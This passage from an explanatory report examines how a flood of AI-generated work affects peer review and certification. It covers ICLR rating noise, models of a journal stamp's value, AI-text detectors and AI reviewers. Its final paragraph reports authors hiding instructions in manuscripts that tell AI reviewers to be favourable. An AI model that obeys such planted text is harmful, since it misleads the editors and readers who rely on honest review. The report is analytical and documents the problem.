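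Nobody knows the true quality of these papers, so Arbuzov and colleagues defined it as what independent reviewers' ratings of a paper would have in common. A paper "belongs" on the accepted list if it is in the top 32% by this measure, because ICLR accepted about 32% of reviewed papers in 2024 and 2025. To estimate how much a single rating reveals about quality, they compared how much reviewers of the same paper disagree with how much papers differ from one another. They then simulated each year's conference, accepting the 32% of papers with the highest average ratings.

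| Year | Papers reviewed | Accepted papers that belong | Accepted papers that fresh reviewers would accept again | Top-tenth papers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 67.5% | 56.4% | 13% |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 65.7% | 54.3% | 15% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 64.8% | 53.6% | 16% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 63.9% | 52.4% | 17% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 58.5% | 47.0% | 25% |

The percentages in the table are model estimates. If the conference picked papers at random, 32% of the accepted papers would belong. Selection in 2027 is therefore much better than random selection, but a paper in the top tenth has a one-in-four chance of rejection, up from about one in eight in 2023.

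Selection was already weak in 2023. About a third of the accepted papers did not belong, and a second set of reviewers would have replaced more than two fifths of the list. Shrinking the conference back to fewer than 5,000 papers would recover only nine percentage points.

Reviewers of the same paper disagreed no more in 2025 than in 2023, so the ratings don't suggest that overwork made reviewers more erratic. Over the same period, the estimated variance in quality between papers fell by a third. Ratings of 8, a clear accept, fell from 12.0% of all ratings to 7.8%, and by 2025 six in ten ratings were just above or just below the borderline. When papers are this close in quality, ordinary disagreement between reviewers is enough to change the result.

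Arbuzov and colleagues couldn't tell whether the new papers were mostly mediocre or reviewers had become reluctant to give high ratings. If the papers were mostly mediocre, the influx could have made selection less accurate even if reviewers were as careful as before. Bergstrom and Gross's loop could still operate, since authors respond to unpredictable verdicts whatever the cause.

The sharp fall in accuracy in 2027 came mostly from two other changes. The average number of reviews per paper dropped from 3.9 to about 3.1, and ICLR replaced its six-level rating scale with a four-level one. Arbuzov and colleagues rebuilt the 2026 conference in their model and changed one feature at a time. Of the 5.4 percentage points lost between 2026 and 2027, fewer reviews accounted for between 2.5 and 3.1 and the coarser scale for between 1.6 and 2.2, depending on which change they made first. Noisier ratings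 accounted for only 0.7.

The coarser scale does so much damage because it creates ties. With three reviews on a four-level scale, 21% of the simulated papers had an average rating exactly at the acceptance cutoff, and the model chose among them at random. The changes to the scale and the number of reviews together account for about half of the decline since 2023. Overload may well have prompted both changes, but a conference could at least restore the finer scale with little difficulty.

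Restoring the number of reviews would be expensive and would help less than one might hope. Let *n* be the number of reviews a paper receives and *N* the noise in a single review, measured as the variance of reviewers' errors divided by the variance of quality. The share of the variation in papers' average ratings that reflects quality is then

*n* / (*n* + *N*)

Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that *N* was 4.21 in 2027. One review therefore gives a share of 19%, three give 42% and four give 49%, before the coarse scale loses some of the information. Reaching 80% would take 17 reviews per paper. If each review takes three hours, as Arbuzov and colleagues assume, that would be more than 1,000 working years for a single conference, compared with about 188 for the actual first round of 2027.

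A smaller increase, back to 3.9 reviews per paper, would take about 50 more working years and, in the model, raise the share of accepted papers that belong from 58.5% to 60.8%. Arbuzov and colleagues would rather redesign the process so that only the leading papers receive full reviews.

The main objection to these estimates is that they use first-round ratings, while ICLR makes decisions after authors have replied and reviewers have conferred. The noise in final ratings shows no clear trend between 2018 and 2025. In 2025, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 before the replies and discussion to 0.33 afterward, largely because reviewers who had given low ratings raised them.

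Arbuzov and colleagues doubt that this agreement means better selection. They simulated similar changes in ratings without giving the simulated reviewers any new information, and for 2025, the share of selected papers that deserved selection fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. But the simulation leaves out the correction of reviewers' mistakes, which is the main purpose of an author's reply, so it shows only that greater agreement can be misleading. The paper also cites NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, which sent 882 papers to two independent committees in 2021. Discussion did little to bring the committees' judgments closer, as the correlation between their average scores rose only from 0.575 to 0.586.

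The yearly figures aren't perfectly comparable. The 2027 ratings come from early in the discussion period and leave out papers already withdrawn by then, while the 2026 ratings are ones that ICLR restored after a security incident. Using a separate archive that includes some of the withdrawn papers lowers the 2027 noise estimate only slightly, from 4.21 to 4.14. More fundamentally, this method would count any prejudice that reviewers share as quality.

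The ratings also don't show whether AI caused the surge in submissions. If ICLR had kept growing at its 2023–2025 rate of 54% a year, it would have reviewed about 26,400 papers for 2027, some 14,000 fewer than it did. It is plausible that the excess came from AI making papers easier to write, but Arbuzov and colleagues had no data to test this.

Some of the excess submissions may be resubmitted papers. Authors withdrew a quarter of the papers that ICLR reviewed for 2025, mostly ones with low ratings. If they decided by ratings alone, about 256 of the withdrawn papers were in the top quarter by quality. Public ratings can't be used to track papers from one conference to the next, so they don't show how many were resubmitted to ICLR or elsewhere.

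## What a stamp is worth when unstamped work gets worse

A stamp's value depends on how stamped items compare with unstamped ones. If 90% of the papers in a journal are sound, compared with 60% of papers elsewhere, a reader can be 30 percentage points more confident in a paper from the journal than in one from elsewhere. If an influx of weak papers elsewhere then cuts the 60% to 20%, the gap widens to 70 points, even though the journal is no better than before. The stamp's premium is this gap in expected quality between stamped items and the unstamped pool, which is all the items without the stamp.

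A curator that remains accurate could therefore gain from a flood of synthetic content. But if synthetic content also got into the journal and cut its figure from 90% to 50%, the premium would return to 30 points. Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Holding the Line*, describe two similar possibilities for news. In one, people lose confidence in facts altogether. In the other, a smaller group of producers stays trusted while readers treat everything else with suspicion. They regard neither as guaranteed and think both may happen at once.

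### Who keeps the premium

A larger premium does not necessarily benefit the audience. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, studied a certifier that inspects goods and chooses how much to tell buyers. In a range of settings, a monopoly certifier earns the most by revealing only whether quality meets a minimal standard, and it can still take a large share of the gains from trade.

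Suppose that goods are worth anything from $0 to $100 to buyers, evenly spread, and only the sellers know what each one is worth. The certifier charges $49 to stamp any good that isn't worthless. If buyers assume that unstamped goods are worthless, every seller who can get a stamp buys one, because stamped goods sell for their average value of $50 and unstamped goods sell for nothing. Only worthless goods then remain unstamped, so the buyers' assumption is correct. The certifier takes $49 of the $50 that a stamp adds to the price, and buyers learn almost nothing about what they are buying.

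Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. Even a monopolist may have to reveal more if sellers can choose how good to make their products, because a seller who gets the same stamp regardless of quality has no reason to invest in it. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, found that a certifier raises quality in this case, but not to the level it would reach if buyers were fully informed.

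Journals seem to leave most of the premium to authors. *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (Fourie, 2026) reports that only 118 of the 600 highest-ranked economics journals charge a submission fee, with a median of $125. Such fees are about 1% of a central estimate of what an acceptance is worth to an author. When the premium grows, a journal that collects so little of it has little more to lose from a false verdict than before.

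### Rejecting unread papers or screening them

In Fourie's model of an overloaded journal, experts can only read a random quarter of submissions, which they judge without error. The journal can reject the rest unread or run them through a faster screen, such as an AI tool, that passes 75% of good papers and 20% of bad ones. All accepted papers get the same stamp, so readers can't tell whether the experts or the screen approved them.

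In this example, the journal receives 2,000 submissions, of which 400 are good. Its experts read 500 and approve the 100 good ones. If the journal rejects the rest, every stamped paper is good, while the 1,900 unstamped papers include 300 good ones, or 16%. The premium is 84 percentage points, or 0.84. If the journal instead uses the screen on the rest, it also stamps 225 of those 300 good papers, along with 240 bad ones. Then 58% of stamped papers are good, compared with 5% of unstamped ones, and the premium is 0.52.

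When 1,200 of the 2,000 papers are good, the ranking reverses:

| Good papers among submissions | Unread papers | Good papers among stamped | Good papers among unstamped | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Rejected | 100% | 16% | 0.84 |
| 20% | Screened | 58% | 5% | 0.52 |
| 60% | Rejected | 100% | 53% | 0.47 |
| 60% | Screened | 89% | 25% | 0.64 |

Rejecting unread papers now leaves 900 good papers unstamped because no expert reached them. More than half of the unstamped papers are good, so a missing stamp is only weak evidence against a paper. The screen stamps 675 of the 900. This lowers the quality of the unstamped pool by 28 percentage points, while the 120 bad papers it also stamps lower the quality of the stamped papers by only 11. The two policies give the same premium, about 0.66, when 41% of submissions are good. Below that share, rejecting unread papers makes the stamp more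 valuable, and above it, screening does.

A higher premium doesn't always mean better screening, however. If the journal stamped every unread paper, the premium when 60% of work is good would be 0.67, slightly higher than with the screen. Nine papers in ten would have the stamp, and only the bad papers the experts had caught would lack it. As with Lizzeri's monopolist, the stamp would be valuable mainly because of what readers infer about the few papers without it. Fourie states that the premium measures what an author would pay for a stamp, not how much readers learn or society gains.

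A flood of bad papers can change which policy makes the stamp more valuable. Suppose 4,000 more papers, all bad, arrive at the journal with 1,200 good papers among 2,000, and the experts can still read only 500. The share of good papers falls from 60% to 20%, and the experts now read one paper in twelve. The premium rises from 0.47 to 0.81 if the journal rejects unread papers, but falls from 0.64 to 0.45 if it screens them. A journal that wants a valuable stamp should therefore switch from screening to rejection.

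But the more valuable stamp reaches fewer good papers. Under rejection, the journal stamps 100 of them after the flood, down from 300, so a good paper's chance of approval falls from 25% to 8%. Multiplying that chance by the premium, the author of a good paper can expect to gain about 0.07 from submitting, down from 0.12. The flood has made the stamp more valuable to have and less worthwhile to apply for. (Fourie leaves open whether AI will in fact lower the share of good work, since it could also help authors to carry out sound ideas that they would otherwise have left unfinished.)

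A curator that earns money from each approval, such as a journal that sold its stamps, has a reason to approve more items even when doing so lowers the value of every stamp. In the first example, with 20% good work, rejection yields 100 stamps worth 0.84 each, or 84 in total, while screening yields 565 stamps worth 0.52 each, or about 295. Fourie shows that the total is never lower under screening than under rejection.

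Rejecting papers unread can also make an author's affiliation matter more. Suppose readers know that 20% of papers from one group of universities are good, and 30% from another. Among unstamped papers, the two groups differ in expected quality by 8.5 percentage points under rejection but only 3.4 under screening, because a paper still unstamped after screening is probably bad whoever wrote it. This happens even if authors' names are hidden from both the experts and the screen. When good work is common in both groups, the effect can reverse.

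The case for rejection depends heavily on the assumption that experts make no mistakes, but the ICLR ratings suggest that real reviewers make many. If the experts passed 80% of good papers and 20% of bad ones, they would be only slightly better than the screen. With 20% of the work good, the premium would then be 0.33 under rejection and 0.42 under screening. At these expert error rates, Fourie's general formula favours screening whatever the share of good work. But the screen may not stay this accurate, since authors can run the same tool on their papers before submitting.

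Fourie also assumes that a rejected paper never gets a stamp elsewhere. Many do find another journal, which removes some good papers from the unstamped pool and weakens the case against rejection. If submitting is costly, rejection may also discourage weak authors more than strong ones, which could change the ranking near the crossing.

A journal could avoid much of the dilemma by telling readers which papers experts had read. If 20% of the work were good, all expert-approved papers would be good, compared with 48% of those that had passed only the screen and 5% of the rest. The expert stamp's premium over unstamped papers would be 0.95, higher than under either single-stamp policy.

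Fourie's numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows which side of the crossing real journals are on. Acceptance rates can't show this, because a journal that rejects a paper for lack of time never learns how good it was. Fourie proposes putting the same manuscripts through both a screen and an independent expert review, which would show how common good work is and how often the screen errs.

### When rewarding polish weakens research

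Fourie treats the papers as fixed, but a stamp also affects what authors choose to work on. In Bichler and Gopal's model, authors divide their effort between substance (what a paper establishes) and polish (how well it is presented). A journal whose reviewers respond to both competes with a platform that checks papers for technical errors but doesn't judge their importance.

Let *κ* be the cost of polish and *ρ* the extent to which working on polish makes substance harder to produce, because both take the author's time. Let *w* be the reward reviewers give for an extra unit of polish, relative to the reward for an extra unit of substance. In the simplest version of the model, the journal brings about more substantive work than the platform only if

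*w* < *κ* / *ρ*

With *w* = 0.6, *ρ* = 0.1 and *κ* = 1, the threshold is 10 and the journal easily passes. If AI cuts *κ* to 0.05, the threshold falls to 0.5 and the journal reduces substantive work, although its reviewers' tastes haven't changed. When polish took a lot of effort, authors had little reason to pursue the reward for it. Now they produce a lot of polish, which still takes time away from research.

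The result holds only if the effort of polishing falls faster than the time it takes. If *κ* and *ρ* fell in proportion, the threshold would not change. If polishing took no time, it couldn't crowd out research, however much reviewers liked it. Correcting grammar may already take almost no time. This is less clear for presentation that authors revise again and again, such as the framing of a paper's contribution.

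In the model, reviewers may still give weight to polish once everyone has it, because better researchers produce more of both polish and substance, so polish remains a clue to substance. Bichler and Gopal give an example in which substance has a cost of 1 and the cost of polish falls from 0.005 to 0.004. Reviewers who weight polish by how well it predicts substance then raise *w* from 0.28 to 0.46, while the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The journal goes from increasing substantive work by about 6% to reducing it by about 2%. This example needs substance to cost at least 200 times as much as polish, and Bichler and Gopal don't suggest that such a reversal is typical.

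If enough worthless papers are more polished than the average good one, reviewers predict quality best by counting polish against a paper. At *Organization Science*, papers with heavily AI-written abstracts fared worse in editors' decisions, which hints that some journals may be close to this point.

Bichler and Gopal recommend review forms on which reviewers assess a paper's contribution and evidence before giving an overall verdict. If these forms lead reviewers to disregard polish, authors have less reason to pursue it, but the journal loses any information about quality that polish provided. This loss is small if reviewers read carefully. It is larger when they are overworked, which is also when a journal is most likely to need the forms.

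### How approved junk can ruin a stamp for good

In Fourie's model, bad papers outside the journal make its stamp more valuable. Bichler and Gopal examine bad papers that the journal approves. In their model, a stamp's value depends on the share of approved papers that are genuine contributions. When reviewers approve some junk, the stamp loses value, and some good authors decide it no longer justifies the wait for review. Junk then makes up a larger share of approved papers, which lowers the stamp's value further and leads more good authors to leave.

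Their numerical example can be scaled to a journal with 1,000 potential authors of genuine papers and reviewers who can handle 1,500 papers per period. As junk submissions rise from 100 to 400, the number of genuine authors who submit falls from about 970 to about 730, and the genuine share of approved papers falls from 91% to 65%. With about 680 junk submissions, about 290 genuine authors still submit, but slightly more junk drives them all away.

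After the collapse, cutting junk submissions back to 400 would not restore the journal. It would still be approving only junk, so good authors would want its stamp only if more than about 65 of them returned together. A temporary scandal could also cause a lasting collapse, but with 400 junk submissions it would have to reduce genuine submissions from 730 to below 65. With 100 junk submissions, it would have to reduce them to about 11. A healthy journal is therefore quite safe from temporary shocks, and the main danger is a sustained rise in junk.

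Editors may not notice the danger if they look only at the quality of their genuine papers. Longer waits drive away the least capable genuine authors first, so the average quality of genuine papers can rise as the journal weakens. Bichler and Gopal advise editors to monitor how much junk they approve and how many genuine authors still submit.

The example probably makes collapse look easier than it is, because its reviewers approve junk just as often as genuine papers. Approved and rejected papers at such a journal would be equally good on average, so by Fourie's measure its stamp would have no premium even before the flood. If reviewers approved junk only a tenth as often as genuine papers, the tipping point under the same equations would be about 1,150 junk submissions instead of 680. If they never approved junk, the journal could still have long waits, but it couldn't fall into this trap.

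The trap also depends on some junk continuing to arrive after the stamp has become worthless. If junk producers want the stamp for its prestige, many would presumably stop submitting too, and a small number of good papers might then be enough to restore its credibility. Cheap generation also doesn't necessarily push a journal to the tipping point. Bichler and Gopal describe a case in which junk submissions rise from 100 towards a ceiling of 200, and the journal survives however cheap generation becomes.

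### Whether readers turn to sources they trust

Readers in these models work out expected quality correctly. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment with *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a leading German newspaper, to test how real readers respond when they learn that fakes are hard to spot. They expected readers to trust all news less but to value the newspaper more relative to the alternatives, because it can better limit the damage from fakes.

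In February and March 2025, 17,199 readers took one of two quizzes, assigned at random. One showed three pairs of pictures and asked which ones AI had generated. The other used similar pictures and asked which countries they were taken in. Readers got 28% of the answers right in the AI quiz, barely better than guessing among its four options, and 88% in the geography quiz.

The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by about 0.3 standard deviations. It slightly lowered trust in every news source the researchers asked about. On a scale from 0 to 3, trust fell by 0.02 for *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and by 0.05 for both Instagram and the tabloid *Bild*.

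Yet among the roughly 6,000 readers whose behaviour the researchers could track, those who took the AI quiz made 2.5% more daily visits to the newspaper over the next three days than those who took the other quiz. After five months, their subscription rate was 1.1 percentage points higher, meaning about a third fewer had cancelled. Campante and colleagues estimate that this retention is worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper.

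The effect on visits faded and was not statistically significant after the first five days, but the gap in subscriptions grew over the five months. That is a little odd, though subscribers may only think about cancelling when a renewal is due. The quiz did not change how much readers said they would pay for news. A follow-up survey in February 2026, with a different sample, found no effect on concern about misinformation or on trust.

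These results support the idea of a rising premium, but only for people who already valued the newspaper. About 94% of participants were subscribers, and all had chosen to take a quiz. The extra visits came from heavy readers, while light readers' behaviour hardly changed. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people who distrust newspapers would turn to one as fakes spread. Readers may also have appreciated the quiz as a service, which would make them more loyal without changing how they saw other sources. One of the four researchers works for the newspaper.

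Campante and colleagues have since registered a larger trial, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), with about 150,000 subscribers. One group received an article and quiz on spotting fake videos, another received an ordinary article, and a third received no email. The registry lists the trial as completed but gives no results. Comparing the first two groups should help show whether learning about fakes has an effect beyond that of hearing from the newspaper.

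Outside an experiment, readers may not know that a trusted source is more careful than the rest. Schellmann and colleagues note that newsrooms do most of their checking before publication and that many readers don't know it happens. They also warn that anyone can now dismiss a true report as AI-generated with almost no effort. Such accusations could reduce an honest newspaper's premium even if its reporting stayed as accurate.

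### When consumers do without the intermediary

People can also use AI to generate their own work instead of choosing between stamped and unstamped work. *Flattening Supply Chains* (Ali, Immorlica and colleagues, 2025) models a creator who makes something once and distributes it to many consumers for a fixed fee. Consumers in the model can make it themselves with the same technology, and they bypass the creator when production is either very expensive or very cheap.

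For example, suppose 10 consumers each pay a fee of 1 for content. Content of quality *q* is worth *q* to each of them and costs *k* × *q*² to produce. At *k* = 1, a consumer producing content alone would choose a quality of 0.5 and gain 0.25. The creator can give each consumer the same gain after the fee by offering a quality of 1.25. This costs 1.56, far less than the 10 the creator collects in fees.

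If *k* falls to 0.005, each consumer could spend 50 on content of quality 100, for a net gain of 50. To compete, the creator would have to offer a quality of 51, which would cost it 13, more than its income. If *k* is 20, even a quality of 1, which only repays the fee, would cost the creator 20.

Large audiences make bypassing much less likely. With 1,000 consumers, *k* would have to fall below about 0.00006 before they left, compared with 0.007 for 10 consumers, because the creator produces once what each of them would otherwise have to produce separately. Bypassing also depends on the fee being fixed. If the fee can rise with quality, but not too steeply, the creator can keep its customers however far production costs fall.

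The result also depends on each consumer spending more on content as it gets cheaper to make, from 0.25 at *k* = 1 to 50 at *k* = 0.005. This seems unlikely for news or research, since people have limited time to read. Ali and colleagues show that when such spending levels off, the creator can survive even as production costs approach zero. But its survival doesn't help consumers much, because it offers just enough quality to stop them leaving, so they are no better off than without the creator.

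Curators judge the work that creators produce. Someone who asks an AI for a summary of the medical evidence still needs to know whether it is right. Making summaries easier to produce doesn't remove that need, and may make a trusted judgment of their accuracy more valuable.

Cheap checking would be a more serious threat to curators. If AI let each of Diamond's 10,000 lenders check the borrower for one cent instead of $200, they could all do so for $100 in total, and they would have little reason to risk a dishonest delegate.

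## How well people and machines pick out synthetic or worthless content

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues found in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol can judge, for about three cents a document, whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Knowing who wrote a text doesn't establish whether it is any good, and curators differ in which of the two they need to know.

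A university that reads admissions essays to learn about applicants needs to know who wrote the essays, and a forum whose members come to talk to other people needs to know who wrote the posts. A medical journal mainly needs to know whether a trial supports the paper's conclusions, whoever wrote the paper. A hotel-review site needs to know whether the reviewer stayed at the hotel. A test for AI can't show this, because it would pass a review by someone paid to invent a stay and might fail one by a real guest who used AI to tidy the grammar.

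Whether AI wrote a manuscript is only a rough guide to its quality, though editors are tempted to judge by it. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, says in Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026) that AI gives articles a sheen while "the underlying argument isn't quite there". At *Organization Science*, heavily AI-written manuscripts fared badly but lightly AI-assisted ones did not, so a ban on all AI writing would have excluded good papers.

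### Telling who wrote a text

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks...*, paid people to label short nonfiction articles. Half came from American publications, and AI models wrote the other half from the same headlines. People who rarely or never used AI for writing did about as well as random guessing, but were confident in their answers. Five people who often used AI for writing did far better, and their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

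Commercial detectors can be about as good. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared detectors on texts ranging from restaurant reviews to novels. The Decoder reports that one of them, Pangram, almost never mislabeled human or AI text in medium and long passages, while its competitors GPTZero and Originality.ai had more trouble with very short ones. Open-source tools flagged up to 78% of human text as AI-generated, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's research brief on the study.

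Desai and colleagues recently ran a much larger test, with more than 36,000 documents. They gave general-purpose AI models one text at a time and a simple instruction, and found that the best models now match Pangram. (One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker.)

| Judge | AI text passed as human | Human text flagged as AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who rarely write with AI (Russell and colleagues) | 43% | 52% |
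| Frequent AI users, individually (same study) | 7% | 4% |
| Majority vote of five frequent users (same study) | 0.7% | 0% |
| GPTZero (same study) | 15% | 0.7% |
| Pangram (same study) | 2% | 2% |
| Pangram 4.1 (Desai and colleagues) | 3% | 0% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (same study) | 3% | 0.01% |

The first two rows are based on 60 articles. The five frequent users were not typical, because Russell and colleagues found one very accurate person and then recruited four others with similar backgrounds. One of the five later caught only 17% of articles by a newer model, and none after the model had tried to make them sound human. This failure did not show in the panel's vote, but a journal that relied on one such reader would not have noticed it. A panel is also expensive. At the study's rate of $2 per reader for each article, five people would charge $100,000 to read 10,000 short articles,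 compared with $270 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

Detectors may perform much worse on text from models they were not trained on. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 versions of AI models rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. They then trained detectors on each company's older models and tested them on its next one, allowing them to wrongly flag 1% of human abstracts. For 18 of 20 new versions, the detectors caught more than 85% of the rewrites. But they caught only 27% of those by GPT-5 and 4% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model. These were the two models whose vocabulary differed most from their predecessors'.

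Adding the new models to the training data helped, but there was still a trade-off between catching rewrites and wrongly flagging human abstracts. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors side by side, one for each version, the detectors caught nearly every rewrite but also flagged 12% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Similarly, Pangram flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts in their test but missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

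This result isn't directly comparable with the 3% of AI texts that Pangram missed in the larger test, because that figure covers texts in which AI supplied both the ideas and the words. The abstracts reported real research by people, and text that mixes human ideas with AI wording is harder to detect. In a smaller sample, Desai and colleagues found that even the best general-purpose models missed about a fifth of the texts in which AI had written or edited a person's ideas.

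AI detectors catch careless users more reliably than determined ones, who may be the people a curator most wants to stop. According to The Decoder, three commercial detectors tested by the research organisation Epoch AI missed at most 0.7% of ordinary AI text but struggled when a model imitated a particular author's style. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that the detectors Pangram and GPTZero recognised fewer than 4% of AI-written abstracts that had been run through software designed to disguise them.

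### How many honest authors a detector accuses

Suppose a journal receives 10,000 submissions and uses a detector that catches 97% of AI-written papers and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If people wrote all the papers, the journal accuses 100 honest authors. If AI wrote 2,000 of them, it accuses 80 honest authors and catches 1,940 AI-written papers, so about 4% of its accusations are false. If AI wrote only 100, it accuses 99 honest authors and catches 97 AI-written papers, so just over half of its accusations are false.

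The detector is equally accurate in all three cases, but the share of papers written by AI differs, and the journal usually doesn't know that share. With a false-positive rate of 0.01%, like that of Gemini 4 Carbon, the detector would wrongly flag about one human-written paper in each case. With the 12% rate of the 23 combined detectors, it would wrongly flag more than 900, even if AI had written 2,000 of the papers.

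Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution first decide what error rate it will tolerate and then compare detectors. In their tests, only Pangram could keep false positives within 0.5% without losing accuracy. Even at that rate, a journal that receives 8,000 human-written submissions could wrongly flag 40 of them. That might be acceptable if an editor takes a second look at flagged submissions, but not if they are rejected automatically.

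In 2026, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS used Pangram to screen papers for one of its tracks and rejected 178 of about 970 submissions (18.4%) without review. At the false-positive rate that Nakajima and Mizuno measured, we would expect Pangram to wrongly flag fewer than one of those submissions, so few of the rejected authors are likely to have written their papers without any AI.

Authors who used a little AI are a harder case. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of human abstracts that AI had lightly edited, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. These flags are correct if a journal bans all AI help but false accusations if it allows AI to fix grammar, and better software can't settle which rule a journal should have.

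A detector's false-positive rate depends on which labels and confidence levels count as a detection. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero and Pangram rarely labeled essays submitted before ChatGPT came out as "AI". When the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted less confident verdicts, GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold.

Detectors also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used GPTZero to check 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 500 that it had labelled human. The two detectors disagreed on 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram had labelled AI-generated and GPTZero labelled human. Whether an author's work is flagged as AI-generated could therefore depend on which detector a newspaper or journal uses.

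Provenance labels avoid some of this guesswork by recording an item's origin when someone makes it. An AI company can build a hidden statistical pattern, called a watermark, into its models' output, and a camera can attach a signed record to a photograph. Russell and colleagues note that watermarks, unlike detectors, require the AI companies' cooperation. A valid label is good evidence of where an item came from, but a missing one shows little, because many tools don't add labels and copying can remove them. A label also doesn't show that an item is true, since a genuine photograph can have a false caption.

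### Whether AI can judge quality

A paper's text may not contain enough information to judge it. The text-only referees in the experiment with AI research agents flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts and 10 of 16 corrected ones. If half of all drafts are flawed, a flag raises the probability that a draft is flawed from 50% to only 52%. With so few drafts, the difference could be due to chance.

Other tests of AI-generated research had similar results. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-generated papers, and that their results show the limits of checking only the final manuscript. In a study described in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), 10 of 37 AI-generated manuscripts passed an automated review, but human reviewers then found fabricated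 or unsupported claims in accepted work.

AI is more promising at finding specific errors, especially when it can examine code and data. Human reviewers miss many of these errors. *No. 034* (Torres, 2026), an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, describes an audit that found substantive coding errors in 26 of 110 published economics and political science papers. AI agents have also found errors in decades-old papers and reference databases, according to Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026).

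But not every model is good at this. Torres also describes a benchmark in which researchers planted 357 errors in real papers, and the choice of model alone changed the share of errors found by 50 percentage points. So a journal that buys a screening service without knowing which model it uses knows little about how many errors the service will miss.

AI can also write useful reviews. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid human experts, chosen because editors and authors had considered those reviews unusually good. The AI reviews were better on every measure they could construct. They also cite comparisons with more mixed results. In one, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT about 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, a medical journal. In another, covering 40 manuscripts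 at a cardiology journal, two editors who did not know which reviews came from AI preferred the AI ones on five of seven criteria.

AI reviewers can give unreliable recommendations. Torres (2026), in *No. 032*, reports a study in which AI models' recommendations on the same papers varied by a factor of six from one model to another. He also describes an experiment in which changing a single instruction made AI reviewers accept more than four times as many of the same published papers. An editor could therefore be wise to ignore an AI's recommendation, even after learning a lot from its comments on a paper's methods.

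AI models have agreed poorly with experts in some tests, but the models were weak by current standards. Boos (2026), in *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences*, describes a study in which five open models sorted 200 transplantation manuscripts into quarters by journal quality. The best set-up was right 35% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In a larger study that Boos cites, AI ratings of papers from leading machine-learning conferences were overconfident, and they were more positive and varied less than human ratings. Ratings that vary little are of limited use for choosing between borderline papers.

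AI reviewers can favour prestigious authors, as human reviewers do. Fourie cites experiments in which AI evaluations of economics papers varied with the author's affiliation, prominence and gender, although the transplantation study found no significant bias by affiliation. Journals can't assume that removing authors' names will prevent such bias, because a model can sometimes identify an author from the text. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named a co-author of 46% of the scientific papers that Desai and colleagues gave it, using only the text of papers published after its training data ended. Identifying an author doesn't necessarily affect a model's verdict.

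Bichler and Gopal separate technical validation, which AI can increasingly do at scale, from judging whether a result matters. They argue that a journal's editors are accountable to a scholarly community for the standards they apply, without assuming that people are better at judging significance. In a trial that scored manuscripts separately for quality and impact, reviewers agreed more about quality than about impact. This is consistent with separating the two tasks, though reviewers who agree can still be wrong.

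### When reviewers use AI without saying so

AAAI, a large AI conference, added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers for its 2026 meeting, according to King and Worthington. At ICLR, many reviewers seem to have let AI write their reviews without telling anyone. Pangram's maker scanned the 75,800 reviews for the 2026 conference and estimated that AI had written about 21% of them entirely, Naddaf reported in *Nature*. More than half showed some sign of AI use. The same scan put only 1% of the submitted papers in the fully AI-generated category, according to a summary of the *Nature* report.

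The 21% estimate comes from a company that sells detectors, but false positives are unlikely to explain much of it. It amounts to about 15,900 reviews, and even a 1% false-positive rate would account for fewer than 800 of them.

The main damage may be that reviewers' verdicts become less independent. Several reviews are better than one because reviewers make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. If two reviewers paste a paper into the same model, they are likely to repeat its mistakes, and the editor may take their agreement as confirmation.

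At the noise level Arbuzov and colleagues estimated for ICLR in 2027, quality accounts for 42% of the variation in papers' average ratings when each paper has three independent reviews, and 32% when it has two. If two of the three reviews always contain the same error, the average counts that error twice and the share falls to 30%. The editor would then do slightly better with just two independent reviews.

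This is an extreme case, since reviewers use different models and instructions. But ICLR papers received about four reviews each in 2026, and if the fully AI-generated ones were spread at random, about a fifth of papers got at least two. Fourie cites a similar theoretical result by Gans about official AI reports, in which giving every referee the same report can make each one more accurate but leave the editor less well informed. A journal may do better to keep the report for the editor or show it to only one referee.

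AI can help reviewers without replacing their judgment. Boos reports that in a randomised study of 20,000 ICLR reviews, reviewers who received AI feedback on their drafts wrote clearer and more useful reviews. But when reviewers hand the whole task to AI, authors can manipulate the result. Boos also reports that researchers from at least 14 institutions hid instructions in their manuscripts telling AI reviewers to be favourable.

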